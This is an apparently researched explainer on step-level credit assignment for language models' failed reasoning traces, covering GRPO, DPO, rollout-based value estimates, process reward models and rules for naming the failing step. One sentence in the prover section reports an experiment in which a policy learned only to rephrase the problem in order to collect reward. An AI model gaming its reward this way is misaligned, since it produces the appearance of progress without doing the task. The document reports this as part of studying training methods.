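# Step-level credit assignment inside incorrect reasoning traces

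## Why a wrong answer does not show which step was wrong

Credit assignment is a standard problem in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system improves through trial and reward. An agent takes many actions and receives a reward at the end, and the learning algorithm has to estimate how much each action contributed to it. The same problem arises with language models that reason in writing, because a model may write thousands of words on a mathematics question before it answers, and training often rewards only the answer. Step-level credit assignment divides that reward among the reasoning steps.

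Consider a short problem. A baker makes 12 trays of 8 rolls each, drops 6 rolls on the floor, packs the rest in bags of 5 and sells each bag for 4 dollars. Her ingredients cost 30 dollars. What is her profit? Suppose a model writes:

1. 12 trays of 8 rolls make 96 rolls.
2. She drops 6, so 90 are left.
3. 90 rolls in bags of 5 make 16 bags.
4. 16 bags at 4 dollars bring in 64 dollars.
5. 64 minus 30 leaves a profit of 34 dollars.

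The right answer is 42 dollars. Steps 1 and 2 are sound. Step 3 is wrong because 90 divided by 5 is 18. The arithmetic in steps 4 and 5 is correct, but it starts from the wrong result in step 3.

A *trace* is the full text of one attempt, including the final answer, and each line of the trace above is a *step*. Real traces are rarely numbered this clearly, so researchers split them at line or paragraph breaks, and studies differ in where they split. A *prefix* is the problem together with the trace up to a given step. The *answer check* is a program that extracts the final answer and compares it with the known one. Its output, the *reward*, is 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. The trace above gets a reward of 0, but it would also get 0 if the model had multiplied wrongly in step 1 or had made its only mistake in the last subtraction. Setlur, Garg and colleagues (2024) point out in *RL on Incorrect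 Synthetic Data Scales the Efficiency of LLM Math Reasoning* that a trace with a wrong answer can contain correct steps, and a trace with a correct answer can contain wrong ones.

### Four ways to train on traces

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each point it gives every possible next token a probability. These probabilities make up its policy, written π. Training on a trace adjusts the model's parameters to make the tokens in the trace more or less likely. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) describes the common training methods with one formula, which takes the parameter change that would make each token more likely and multiplies it by a coefficient. A positive coefficient makes the token more likely, and a negative one makes it less likely. The methods differ in where the traces come from and how they set the coefficient.

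Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model to imitate worked solutions written by people or a stronger model. Every token gets a coefficient of 1. The resulting model, called the SFT policy, is the usual starting point for the other methods.

Rejection fine-tuning (RFT) uses training examples generated by the model itself. In *Scaling Relationship on Learning Mathematical Reasoning with Large Language Models*, Yuan, Yuan and colleagues (2023) sampled up to 100 solutions per training question from an SFT policy. They discarded solutions with a wrong answer or a faulty calculation, kept one for each distinct list of equations, and fine-tuned on what remained. This raised the accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, from 35.9% to 41.7%. About 53 of the model's 100 samples per question were correct. The rest had a coefficient of zero, so the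 model learned nothing from them.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) does use the failures. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, designed it for human judgements about which of two responses is better. In mathematics the answer check can supply the judgement, with a correct trace $y^+$ as the preferred text and a wrong trace $y^-$ as the rejected one. Training minimises the loss

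$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y^+\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+\mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y^-\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^-\mid x)}\right)\right]$$

Here $x$ is the problem, $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen reference model, usually the SFT policy. The logistic function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β controls how far the model can move from the reference. The loss falls when the correct trace becomes more probable relative to the wrong one, with both measured against the reference.

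Each pair gets one weight, which is larger when the model ranks the two traces in the wrong order. Training uses that weight to raise the log-probability of all of $y^+$ and lower that of all of $y^-$. Since the log-probability of a trace is a sum over its tokens, the correct line about 96 rolls is pushed down along with the incorrect division. If the two traces open with identical words, the two effects cancel over that opening, but separately sampled traces need not share one.

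GRPO, short for group relative policy optimization, also comes from *DeepSeekMath*. An older method, PPO, trains a second model of similar size to estimate how well things are going at each token. GRPO drops that model to save memory and computation. It samples a group of $G$ traces for the same problem, obtains their rewards $r_1,\dots,r_G$, and gives trace $i$ the advantage

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

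Every token of trace $i$ then gets the same advantage, $A_i$. The full objective also limits the size of each update and penalises drift from a reference model, but when only the final answer is rewarded, the advantage is the only part that depends on whether the trace succeeded.

### One group in numbers

Suppose the model attempts the baker problem four times and reaches 42 dollars once. The rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.25. *Not All Tokens Deserve Equal Credit* (2026) divides by $G$ when computing the standard deviation, which gives √0.1875, or about 0.433. The correct trace gets an advantage of 0.75/0.433 ≈ +1.73, and each wrong trace gets −0.25/0.433 ≈ −0.58. Some versions of GRPO, including the one in *Max Out GRPO Signal* (2026), don't divide by the standard deviation, so the advantages are +0.75 and −0.25.

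If the trace with 16 bags is one of the three failures, all its tokens get −0.58, so the correct multiplication in step 1 receives the same penalty as the faulty division in step 3. *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) states as a theorem that, with a reward only at the end, GRPO distinguishes good traces from bad ones but makes no distinction inside a trace. Yang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *InT*, also object that a negative advantage marks a trace as worse than its group without specifying what the model should have written instead.

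### Continuation value and step advantage

*A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) describes the credit assignment problem as determining which actions are causally responsible for the result. To make this computable, researchers compare the chance of success just before and just after a step.

Write $y_{1:i}$ for the first $i$ steps of a trace. The *continuation value* of a prefix is the probability of a correct final answer when policy π writes the rest:

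$$V^{\pi}(x, y_{1:i}) = \Pr\left(\text{final answer correct} \mid \pi \text{ continues from } (x, y_{1:i})\right)$$

In practice researchers estimate it from *rollouts*, which are continuations sampled from the prefix to the end. The *step advantage* is the change in continuation value that one more step brings about:

$$A^{\pi}(y_i) = V^{\pi}(x, y_{1:i}) - V^{\pi}(x, y_{1:i-1})$$

In reinforcement learning, the standard advantage is $Q(s,a) - V(s)$, where $V(s)$ is the expected reward in state $s$ and $Q(s,a)$ is the expected reward after taking action $a$ there. The two functions usually need separate treatment because the same action can lead to different states. When a robot pushes a door, for example, the door may or may not open. In text, the state is the prefix, the action is the next step, and the next state is always the old prefix with that step appended. Kazemnejad, Aghajohari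 and colleagues (2024), in *VinePPO*, give this transition probability 1 and assign no reward before the end. The $Q$-value of a step therefore equals the value of the prefix it creates. Setlur and colleagues can thus define the advantage as a difference between the $Q$-values of two successive steps, because the value of the state before a step equals the $Q$-value of the previous step.

The table shows continuation values for the baker trace, invented for illustration, and the penalty from the version of GRPO that does not divide by the standard deviation.

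| Prefix ends with | Continuation value | Step advantage | GRPO advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| the problem | 0.25 | – | – |
| step 1 (96 rolls) | 0.30 | +0.05 | −0.25 |
| step 2 (90 left) | 0.45 | +0.15 | −0.25 |
| step 3 (16 bags) | 0.05 | −0.40 | −0.25 |
| step 4 (64 dollars) | 0.01 | −0.04 | −0.25 |
| step 5 (34 dollars) | 0.00 | −0.01 | −0.25 |

For any trace, the step advantages add up to the reward minus the starting value, because the intermediate values cancel. In this example, the sum is 0 − 0.25 = −0.25. Pang and Wang (2026) base a proof on this identity in *Not All Reasoning Generalizes*. GRPO also gets −0.25 here, because the group average happens to equal the starting value, but it assigns the full −0.25 to every step.

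Step 4 has a slightly negative advantage although its multiplication is right. After step 3, the model still had a small chance of going back to check the division, and it lost most of that chance by carrying on. A step's advantage therefore measures progress towards the correct answer, which usually but not always matches whether the step is valid. The advantage also depends on which model continues the trace, since a stronger one would recover from "16 bags" more often. Setlur and colleagues treat the choice of this model as a design decision.

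### How much harm the uniform penalty does

GRPO works better than these problems would suggest. In *DeepSeekMath*, it raised a 7-billion-parameter model's score on MATH, a set of competition problems, from 46.8% to 51.7%, using a learned reward model to score 64 samples per question. Kazemnejad and colleagues acknowledge that methods with uniform credit often perform strongly, even though accurate credit is considered critical in reinforcement learning theory.

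The group of four shows part of the reason. Suppose all four traces contain step 1 word for word. The step receives +1.73 from the correct trace and −0.58 from each of the three wrong ones, which add up to zero. The line "16 bags" occurs only in a wrong trace, so nothing offsets its penalty. Pang and Wang prove a general version of this for a form of GRPO that does not divide by trace length. As the group grows, the expected update approaches the one that true step advantages would produce, apart from a scaling factor that depends on the problem's difficulty.

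Uniform credit is therefore roughly right on average, but noisy. *Outcome-Grounded Advantage Reshaping for Fine-Grained Credit Assignment in Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) splits the signal at each token into that token's own contribution and the sum of the other tokens' contributions. For step 2 of the baker trace, the step's own share is +0.15 and the other steps' share is −0.40, so a helpful step is penalized. Other traces will eventually correct this if enough of them include a similar step, but long traces seldom overlap that much. Yang and colleagues argue that over hundreds of steps the noise can overwhelm the signal. Kazemnejad and colleagues found that most steps barely changed the chance of success on a subset of MATH, so a uniform penalty falls mostly on steps that had little to do with the failure.

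Outcome rewards can teach a model which steps to avoid if it samples enough traces. The case for step-level credit is therefore about efficiency, and it depends on how many fewer traces the model would need if the failing step were identified directly.

### Why failed traces matter

On hard problems, most of the traces a model produces fail. Yang and colleagues assembled a set of Olympiad-level problems on which more than 80% of groups contained no correct trace at the start of training. *Don't Waste Mistakes* (2025) reports that, with 16 traces per problem, nearly 45% of groups were entirely wrong early in training and about 35% still were at the end. Earlier work that Yang and colleagues cite found that failed traces were also 10,000 to 15,000 tokens longer on average than successful ones, so they take more computation to generate. Much of that text may be good reasoning, and the model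 has already generated all of it by the time the answer is checked.

Outcome rewards provide no training signal when every trace in a group fails, because every reward equals the group mean of 0, which makes every advantage 0. If each trace succeeds with probability $p$, all $G$ traces in a group fail with probability $(1-p)^G$. For 16 traces, *I-SDPO* (2026) puts this at 18.5% when $p$ is 0.1 and 2.8% when $p$ is 0.2; at 0.01 it is about 85%. *Train Less, Learn More* (2026) finds a correlation of −0.86 across training checkpoints between the share of all-fail problems and relative performance, but weaker checkpoints would fail more often anyway, so the correlation doesn't measure how much the missing signal hurts performance. Step-level credit may still be possible when $p$ is small but above zero, because some prefixes may have a usable continuation value. If $p$ is exactly zero, every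 prefix the model can reach also has a value of zero, because the starting value is an average over what can follow. Every step advantage is then zero, and finding the failing step requires information from outside the model's own attempts, such as a reference solution.

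## Estimating the value of each step by sampling continuations

The baker example used made-up continuation values. Nobody can calculate these values exactly for a real model, because that would require knowing the probability of every text the model might write after each step. Researchers instead estimate them from rollouts. This is called Monte Carlo (MC) estimation, and many papers refer to "MC estimation" or "MC labels".

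### The procedure

For a failed trace of $T$ steps, the procedure is:

1. Cut the trace after each step. With the bare problem as prefix 0, this gives $T+1$ prefixes.
2. Sample $k$ rollouts from each prefix. The complete trace needs none, because it already has an answer and the answer is wrong, so its value is 0.
3. Run the answer check on every rollout. The share of correct answers from prefix $i$ is the estimated value $\hat V_i$.
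4. Subtract neighbouring values to get the step advantages, $\hat A_i = \hat V_i - \hat V_{i-1}$.

Suppose $k$ is 8 and the model solves the baker problem correctly in 2 of 8 rollouts from the start, 3 after step 1, 4 after step 2, and none after steps 3 and 4. The finished trace has a wrong answer, so its value is 0. The estimated values are then 0.25, 0.375, 0.5, 0, 0 and 0, and the advantages of the five steps are +0.125, +0.125, −0.5, 0 and 0. The largest change is at step 3, the faulty division.

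These advantages sum to −0.25. In every failed trace, the sum is the negative of the starting value, whether the values are exact or noisy estimates. If the rollouts after step 2 overestimate the value by 0.1, the advantage of step 2 is 0.1 too high, that of step 3 is 0.1 too low, and the others don't change. The fixed sum also limits the net blame across steps. On a problem that the model solves once in 50 attempts, the advantages of a failed trace sum to −0.02, so a single step can show a large drop only if earlier steps raised the value.

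Sampling continuations from every step takes a lot of compute. A trace of 20 steps with 8 rollouts per prefix needs 160 rollouts. If each rollout is about as long as the part of the trace it replaces, together they contain as much text as 84 complete traces, more than five times what GRPO generates per problem with a group size of 16.

### Hard and soft labels

*Math-Shepherd* (Wang, Li et al., 2023) used rollouts instead of human annotators to label training data for a process reward model (PRM), a model that scores individual reasoning steps. Earlier PRMs learned from human step labels, which are costly because annotators have to understand the mathematics. *Math-Shepherd* defines a good step as one from which the right answer can still be reached. A fine-tuned model, called the "completer", wrote eight continuations of each prefix, which provided step labels for about 170,000 solutions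 to GSM8K problems and 270,000 to MATH problems.

They turned the rollouts into soft and hard labels. A soft label is the success rate, and a hard label is 1 if at least one rollout succeeds and 0 otherwise. In the baker example with eight rollouts, steps 1 and 2 have soft labels of 0.375 and 0.5 and hard labels of 1, while both labels are 0 for steps 3 and 4.

To check the labels, Wang and colleagues annotated 160 GSM8K steps by hand. With a 70-billion-parameter completer and four rollouts, the hard labels were right 86% of the time. The sample size gives a margin of error of about five percentage points, and grade-school problems are the easy case. More rollouts made the hard labels less accurate, which the team attributed to false positives. The arithmetic supports this explanation. If the completer recovers from a wrong step with probability $p$, at least one of $N$ rollouts succeeds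 with probability $1-(1-p)^N$. For $p = 0.1$, the wrong step is labelled good 34% of the time with 4 rollouts, 57% with 8 and 81% with 16.

Soft labels don't have this problem, and they moved closer to the human labels as the number of rollouts grew. Still, PRMs trained on hard and soft labels performed about equally well. Reinforcement learning with rewards from the hard-label PRM at every step raised a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model's accuracy on GSM8K from 77.9% to 84.1%, compared with 81.8% for a reward model that scored only whole solutions.

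### How noisy the estimates are

When a prefix has true value $p$, its estimated value has a standard error of

$$\text{SE}(\hat V) = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{k}}$$

At $p = 0.5$, the standard error of a value estimate is 0.25 with 4 rollouts, 0.18 with 8 and 0.125 with 16. A step advantage is the difference between two such estimates, so its error is larger. With 8 rollouts at each of two prefixes whose values are near 0.5, the standard error of the advantage is 0.25, and a measured drop of that size could easily be chance. Reducing the standard error to 0.05, enough to detect a drop of 0.1, takes about 200 rollouts per prefix, or 4,000 for a trace of 20 steps.

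Large drops in value are easier to detect, and many methods check only whether any rollout succeeds. This check can produce a false zero, where every sampled rollout fails even though the prefix has a positive value. For a prefix with value $p$ and $k$ independent rollouts, this happens with probability $(1-p)^k$.

| True value of the prefix | No success in 4 rollouts | No success in 8 | No success in 16 |
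|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 81% | 66% | 44% |
| 0.1 | 66% | 43% | 19% |
| 0.2 | 41% | 17% | 3% |
| 0.5 | 6% | 0.4% | below 0.01% |

On a hard problem, where even a sound prefix may have a value of 0.1 or 0.2, a handful of rollouts isn't enough to distinguish a sound prefix from a hopeless one. Longer traces are worse because each extra prefix adds another chance of a false zero, where every rollout fails even though the prefix can still lead to a correct answer. With 4 rollouts per prefix, the chance of at least one false zero is 28% for five prefixes of value 0.5 and 72% for twenty. Any rule that places the error at the first zero will therefore often pick a step that did no harm.

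How much random error matters depends on what the labels are for. A PRM learns from many thousands of labels, so some of the error averages out, whereas a method that singles out one step in one trace can use only that trace's rollouts. *Rewarding Progress* (Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues, 2024) measured the trade-off between more traces and more rollouts per prefix for a trained step scorer. More traces worked better with a small sampling budget, and more rollouts per prefix worked better with a large one. *From Static to Dynamic* (2025) instead varies the number of rollouts by prefix, using an adaptive search that starts at 6 and can go up to 32.

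Sampling more continuations reduces random error, but not the systematic error from an answer check that accepts continuations that reach the right number through a bad argument.

### Searching instead of scanning

*Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (Luo, Liu and colleagues, 2024) introduces OmegaPRM, a method that reduces the computation needed. It searches only for the first error, since earlier work had suggested that labels up to that point are enough to train a PRM. The search starts at the midpoint of a failed trace. If at least one rollout from there succeeds, the method treats the first half as sound and searches the second half. If none succeeds, it searches the first half. It repeats this on the chosen half until one step is left.

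Binary search over a trace in 16 pieces takes four rounds, or 32 rollouts at $k = 8$, while a full scan takes 128. For a trace of $M$ steps, the number of rollouts grows with $k \log M$ rather than $kM$. Luo and colleagues report that OmegaPRM produced 15 million labelled examples with the same computation that produced 200,000 by full scan, a 75-fold gain in efficiency. Binary search over 16 pieces accounts for only about a factor of four of this gain. Much of the rest presumably comes from storing the rollouts in a tree and starting new searches from the failed ones.

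Binary search relies on the assumption that once all rollouts from one prefix fail, rollouts from every later prefix would fail too. If the rollouts from the midpoint all fail, no later prefixes are sampled to check this. Luo and colleagues state the condition as an absence of false positives and false negatives.

If a prefix's true value is exactly zero, every later prefix in the trace also has a value of zero, because a prefix's value is an average over the values of its possible continuations, none of which can be negative. This holds only if the model that wrote the trace also samples the rollouts. A weaker model may have no chance of succeeding from some prefix and still succeed once a stronger model has written the next step.

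A trace can recover from a low value if that value is above zero. From a prefix of value 0.05, the model may notice its mistake and raise the value to 0.5 or higher. This happens in at most 10% of continuations, because at least half of those that reach 0.5 succeed and only 5% succeed in total. Ten percent is still a lot of traces in a dataset of thousands. Eight rollouts from a prefix of value 0.05 will also all fail about two times out of three, giving a false estimate of zero. The search then continues in the earlier half of the steps and marks a step at or before that point as the error. Luo and colleagues reduced the problem by dropping questions that were too hard or too easy for their model.

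Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, tried a related search on long traces from Qwen3-4B, an open reasoning model. They had already sampled 4 to 8 rollouts at many prefixes of each trace. For 818 failed traces, they used these rollouts to find a reference step after which the success rate stayed at or below 0.1. The search read the stored success rates at every second step, then bisected the interval where the value was lost. It came within two steps of the reference in 80.4% of cases and read an average of 6.6 prefixes per trace.

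That figure doesn't reflect sampling noise, because the search used the same rollouts that defined the reference. Its misses come from stored rates it skipped. Fresh rollouts might point to a different step. Subhnil and colleagues report that two separate collections of rollouts put some of the same traces into different failure categories. "Within two steps" is also a loose criterion, because the window covers five steps of at least 400 tokens each. The result shows that a search can use far fewer rollouts and still recover most of what a fuller scan would have found, but not that the scan itself was right.

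### Best-of-K values

The obvious model to sample the rollouts from is the one in training. Setlur and colleagues, in *RL on Incorrect Synthetic Data*, chose an idealised stronger version of it, the best-of-K policy. This policy samples $K$ continuations and keeps a correct one if there is one. If each continuation succeeds with probability $p$, all $K$ fail with probability $(1-p)^K$, so the value of the prefix becomes

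$$V_K = 1-(1-p)^K$$

A hard label from $K$ rollouts is therefore a single random draw from the best-of-K policy. The table uses the invented values of the baker trace and $K = 5$, the number of rollouts that Setlur and colleagues used.

| Prefix ends with | Value, K = 1 | Step advantage, K = 1 | Value, K = 5 | Step advantage, K = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the problem | 0.25 | – | 0.76 | – |
| step 1 (96 rolls) | 0.30 | +0.05 | 0.83 | +0.07 |
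| step 2 (90 left) | 0.45 | +0.15 | 0.95 | +0.12 |
| step 3 (16 bags) | 0.05 | −0.40 | 0.23 | −0.72 |
| step 4 (64 dollars) | 0.01 | −0.04 | 0.05 | −0.18 |
| step 5 (34 dollars) | 0.00 | −0.01 | 0.00 | −0.05 |

The faulty division stands out more, but the correct multiplication in step 4 also gets more than four times the penalty. The order of the prefixes by value doesn't change, because $V_K$ rises whenever $p$ does. With exact values, choosing the prefix with the lowest value would therefore pick the same step for any $K$.

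Setlur and colleagues give two reasons for using a larger $K$. One is that training can then improve on a policy that is already better than the SFT policy. The other is that the estimates have lower variance, because most values move towards 1, where success is nearly certain and there is little left to vary. The variance claim is only true for fairly good prefixes. One draw from the best-of-K policy has variance $V_K(1-V_K)$, and one ordinary rollout has variance $p(1-p)$. Since $V_K$ is larger than $p$, the best-of-K draw has the lower variance only if $V_K$ is also larger than $1-p$, which means

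$$(1-p)^K < p$$

For $K = 5$, the variance falls only if $p$ is above about 0.245. At $p = 0.5$ it falls from 0.25 to 0.03, but at $p = 0.1$ it rises from 0.09 to 0.24. A search for the failing step deals mostly with low values, since the value of a failed trace must eventually reach zero.

Each best-of-5 draw also uses five samples. If both estimates get the same number of samples, best-of-5 has lower variance only when $p$ is above about 0.45. A researcher can avoid the waste by estimating $p$ from all the samples and putting it into the formula for $V_K$, but then the best-of-K value contains no information beyond the plain success rate, and $K$ changes the relative size of the penalties.

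### Rollouts from a different model

*Rewarding Progress* samples rollouts from a separate model, the prover policy, instead of the base policy being trained. Outcome rewards already credit steps, on average, by their advantage under the base policy, so adding those advantages as an extra reward doesn't change the direction of the average update. Better estimates of them can still make each update less noisy, which is the idea behind VinePPO. A weak base policy also fails from almost every prefix, so its step advantages are all close to zero.

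A very strong prover is no better, because it succeeds from almost any prefix. A good step, a bad step and a line that restates the question all leave its success rate near 1. In one experiment, rewarding a model with a strong prover's success rates produced a policy that only rephrased the problem. A useful prover has to succeed after the base policy's good steps and fail after its bad ones, without ranking the steps too differently from the base policy.

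A best-of-K version of the base policy meets both conditions when values are low. For small $p$, $V_K$ is close to $Kp$, so differences between steps grow by a factor of about $K$ while their order stays the same. If $K$ is too large, every value approaches 1 and the differences vanish again.

This was tested on MATH with Gemma models of 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters. Scorers were trained to predict the prover's step advantages and then used in beam search, which extends several partial solutions in parallel and keeps the best-scored ones. For the 2B model, a best-of-4 prover beat best-of-2 and best-of-32 at every beam size. For the 27B model, the 9B model was a better prover than the 27B model.

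Wang and colleagues had found that larger completers gave more accurate labels, which looks like the opposite result, but the two studies measured different things. *Math-Shepherd* compared labels with human judgements of whether a step was correct, whereas *Rewarding Progress* measured how many problems the base policy solved with the scorer's help. Finding which step is mathematically wrong may well require a stronger completer than finding which step a particular model should avoid.

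### Comparison with human and model-judged labels

*Math-Shepherd* and OmegaPRM both reported encouraging comparisons with PRM800K, a dataset of human step labels. In the OmegaPRM study, a fine-tuned Gemini Pro model solved 67.2% of a 500-problem subset of MATH by majority vote over 64 attempts. Weighting the votes with a PRM raised this to 67.6% when the PRM was trained on PRM800K and to 69.4% when it was trained on OmegaPRM labels. However, these tests measure how well a PRM picks correct answers, which it can do without being able to locate the error in a wrong solution.

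Zhang, Zheng and colleagues at Alibaba tested both abilities in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025). They trained 7-billion-parameter PRMs on labels from three sources: eight rollouts per step, a 72-billion-parameter language model that judged each step directly, and the human annotators of PRM800K. They then evaluated the PRMs on ProcessBench, where a model must find the first wrong step of a solution or recognise that there is none. The benchmark's F1 score combines accuracy on flawed and on sound solutions. The last column of the table gives the accuracy across seven benchmarks when the PRM picks one of eight sampled solutions.

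| Source of labels | Training examples | F1, GSM8K | F1, MATH | F1, OlympiadBench | F1, Omni-MATH | F1, average | Best of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rollouts | 860,000 | 74.0 | 47.3 | 19.4 | 19.8 | 40.1 | 65.9 |
| Judge model | 860,000 | 60.9 | 49.5 | 39.4 | 36.1 | 46.5 | 65.3 |
| People | 264,000 | 68.2 | 62.6 | 50.7 | 44.3 | 56.5 | 64.9 |

Rollout labels were the worst of the three for finding errors and the best for picking answers, although the differences in the last column are small and a majority vote scored 66.2. Their weakness at finding errors is concentrated in hard mathematics. They were the best of the three on GSM8K but far behind on the two olympiad-level sets.

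The comparison with the judge model is better controlled because both PRMs learned from the same 860,000 solutions. The human labels cover different solutions and only MATH problems, which makes their lead on harder benchmarks more impressive but harder to attribute to the labels alone.

Zhang and colleagues attribute the result to a mismatch of targets. A rollout label predicts whether the completer will get the right answer, while ProcessBench tests whether the step is valid. These differ when a completer recovers from an error or fails after a valid step. On Omni-MATH, the PRM trained on rollout labels flagged an error in nearly half of the error-free solutions. False zeros would produce this pattern, since all eight rollouts from a valid step often fail on a very hard problem. But false zeros can't be the only problem, because a PRM trained on the public *Math-Shepherd* data accepted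 95% of error-free solutions on the same benchmark and found only 4% of the errors. That PRM did especially badly on flawed solutions that still end in the right answer. It located the error in 3.8% of them on average, compared with 38.2% for the PRM trained on human labels.

Rollouts and the judge agreed on where the error was in about 40% of the solutions. A PRM trained on only those solutions clearly beat one trained on all the rollout labels and roughly matched one trained on all the judge's labels. Labels are evidently more useful for training when two independent methods agree on the step.

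One study compared ways to turn eight rollouts into a label and got the best results from the strictest, which marks a step wrong only if every rollout fails. On filtered data, these hard labels also did substantially better than soft ones. Luo and colleagues had found the reverse, with 70.1% accuracy at classifying steps for soft labels and 63.3% for hard ones, and Wang and colleagues had found no real difference. The three studies used different completers, data and tests, so they don't settle which kind of label is better.

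Later work still commonly criticized rollout labels as compute-intensive and noisy. *SCAN* (2025) names these as the two main challenges, and *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (August 2026), a survey, says the central challenge for PRMs is getting reliable step labels without exhaustive human annotation. The gap between value and validity matters less for credit assignment than for a PRM meant to check proofs, because the goal is to find the step that led this model to a wrong answer. Noise is a bigger concern, especially on hard problems, where failed traces are most common and sound prefixes most often seem unlikely to lead to the right answer.

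## Rules for naming the failing step, and how often one step is to blame

A training method needs a rule for choosing which step to penalise, based on continuation values or other evidence. Researchers use at least five such rules, which can pick out different steps in the same trace. In some failed traces no single step is to blame, so the usefulness of any rule depends on how common those traces are.

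### Five rules

The most familiar rule picks the first invalid step, meaning the first that contains a mathematical error or doesn't follow from the steps before it. Models have to find this step on ProcessBench. The rule ignores continuation values and requires a judge that can follow the mathematics, which may be a person, a language model or a trained PRM.

Hwang, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *SELF-EXPLORE*, instead sample four rollouts from each step of a failed trace and pick the *first pit*, the first step after which none of the rollouts reaches the correct answer. They acknowledge that this step may be wrong, or may be one the model can't use. They discard traces that have no pit. Such traces can occur because the SFT policy writes the traces but a model trained by rejection fine-tuning generates the rollouts, and that model may succeed from every step.

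Setlur and colleagues pick the first step with the lowest value, using the best-of-5 policy described earlier. If any step has no successful rollouts, the lowest value is zero, and the first step with that value is also the first pit, provided both rules use the same rollouts. When every step has at least one successful rollout, the first-pit rule returns nothing, but the lowest-value rule still returns a step, even if the model solves the problem from there 30% of the time.

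A researcher can also pick the step with the largest drop in value, which is the step with the lowest advantage. This most directly measures which step did the most damage. A step can have a low value simply because the previous step did, and then its advantage is close to zero. Setlur and colleagues base their theory on advantages, and they describe choosing a step by value as an approximation that avoids computing an advantage for each step.

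Subhnil and colleagues want the step at which the trace loses its last real chance. They replace the value at each step with the highest value at that step or any later one:

$$V_t^* = \max_{t' \ge t} V_{t'}$$

$V_t^*$ can stay level or fall as the trace goes on, but it can't rise. The failing step is the first one where $V_t^*$ is 0.1 or less. The rest of this section calls this the no-recovery rule. The threshold is 0.1 so that a single lucky rollout out of 16, which gives a value of 0.0625, doesn't make a prefix count as recoverable.

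### The rules applied to one trace

Suppose a failed trace has six reasoning steps followed by a wrong answer. A researcher samples ten rollouts from the problem alone and ten from the end of each step.

| Prefix ends with | Correct rollouts out of 10 | Value | Step advantage | Highest value from here on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the problem | 6 | 0.6 | – | 0.7 |
| step 1 | 7 | 0.7 | +0.1 | 0.7 |
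| step 2 | 2 | 0.2 | −0.5 | 0.4 |
| step 3 | 4 | 0.4 | +0.2 | 0.4 |
| step 4 | 0 | 0.0 | −0.4 | 0.2 |
| step 5 | 2 | 0.2 | +0.2 | 0.2 |
| step 6 | 0 | 0.0 | −0.2 | 0.0 |

The largest drop is at step 2, which takes the value from 0.7 to 0.2. The first pit is step 4, because none of its ten rollouts succeeds, and it is also the first step with the lowest value, since no value can be below zero. The no-recovery rule gives step 6, because the value after step 5 is still 0.2. The first invalid step could be any of the six, or none of them if the mistake is in the answer line.

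Each of these choices has some merit. Step 2 lowered the chance of success the most, but one step later the model had a 40% chance again. Step 6 removed the last measurable chance, but that chance was small and most of the loss came earlier. Step 4 looks like a compromise, but if the same model wrote the trace and the rollouts, the measured success rate of zero after step 4 must be too low, since two rollouts succeed after step 5.

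The first pit also depends heavily on the number of rollouts. If the shares in the table were the true values, four rollouts from step 2 would all fail 41% of the time, and in those cases the first pit would move from step 4 to step 2. Hwang and colleagues observed this effect on MATH with Mistral-7B. The first pit was on average at step 1.86 with 4 rollouts per step, 2.19 with 8, 2.61 with 16 and 3.13 with 32. Many of the steps where all 4 rollouts failed therefore had at least one success among 32.

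But they don't regard the earlier pits as mistakes. A step from which the model succeeds once in 32 tries is still recoverable, but if the model can find a safer route, avoiding that step may be better. Defining a failing step as one that makes success impossible or as one that makes it unlikely is a choice about what to train, and more rollouts don't settle it.

The no-recovery rule has a different weakness. It depends on what happens later in the trace. If the value of step 5 had been 0 instead of 0.2, the failing step would be step 4, even though step 4 and the text before it would be the same. Subhnil and colleagues prove more generally that if different continuations of a prefix can lead to different highest values, no method that reads only the prefix can recover the exact $V_t^*$ of the trace. The first-pit rule doesn't have this problem, since it needs only the steps up to the pit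 and the rollouts from them.

Setlur and colleagues add to the disagreement by using the term "critical step" in two ways. In their introduction, critical steps are those the model can't recover from. When they later define the term through advantages, critical steps are those with a *high* advantage, which the model has to get right to solve the problem. In the table above, the first meaning points to step 4 or step 6, and the second to steps 3 and 5, which raised the value. Both meanings rest on the idea that the choice of the next step matters a great deal at some points in a solution, so a good choice has a high advantage and a bad one may be one the model can't recover from. But a method that penalises critical steps in the first sense would do harm if applied to critical steps in the second.

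### Why a logical error and a loss of value can come apart

A model can make a mistake and then fix it. In the baker problem, it might write that 12 trays of 8 make 86 rolls, check the multiplication two lines later and continue with 96. The line with 86 is the first invalid step, but it may barely have lowered the chance of success. If the model then makes a different mistake and doesn't notice it, the second mistake causes the wrong answer. Reasoning models often revise earlier work in their long traces, which is why Subhnil and colleagues don't use validity to define the failing step.

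An error also can't lower a value much if it was already near zero. Yang and colleagues collected 334 problems from Omni-MATH that Qwen3-4B-Instruct had failed to solve in 128 attempts each. A judge located the first error in the model's failed traces, and the model then continued from different points. It succeeded 0.098% of the time when starting from the problem, 0.073% when continuing from just before the error, and 0.071% when continuing from just after it. The model was almost certain to fail with or without the error. A rule based on drops in value would find the right step on such problems only by luck, because detecting a difference of 0.002 percentage points would take an impractically large number of rollouts.

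Conversely, a valid step can leave the model unable to continue. Suppose a problem asks for the sum of the squares of the five roots of a quintic equation. The quick way is to compute the sum from the coefficients. A model that writes "first find the five roots" has made no error, but quintic equations have no general formula for their roots, and the model may spend the rest of the trace on a hopeless calculation. Any value-based rule may identify that sentence as the failing step, whereas a judge looking for errors would pass over it.

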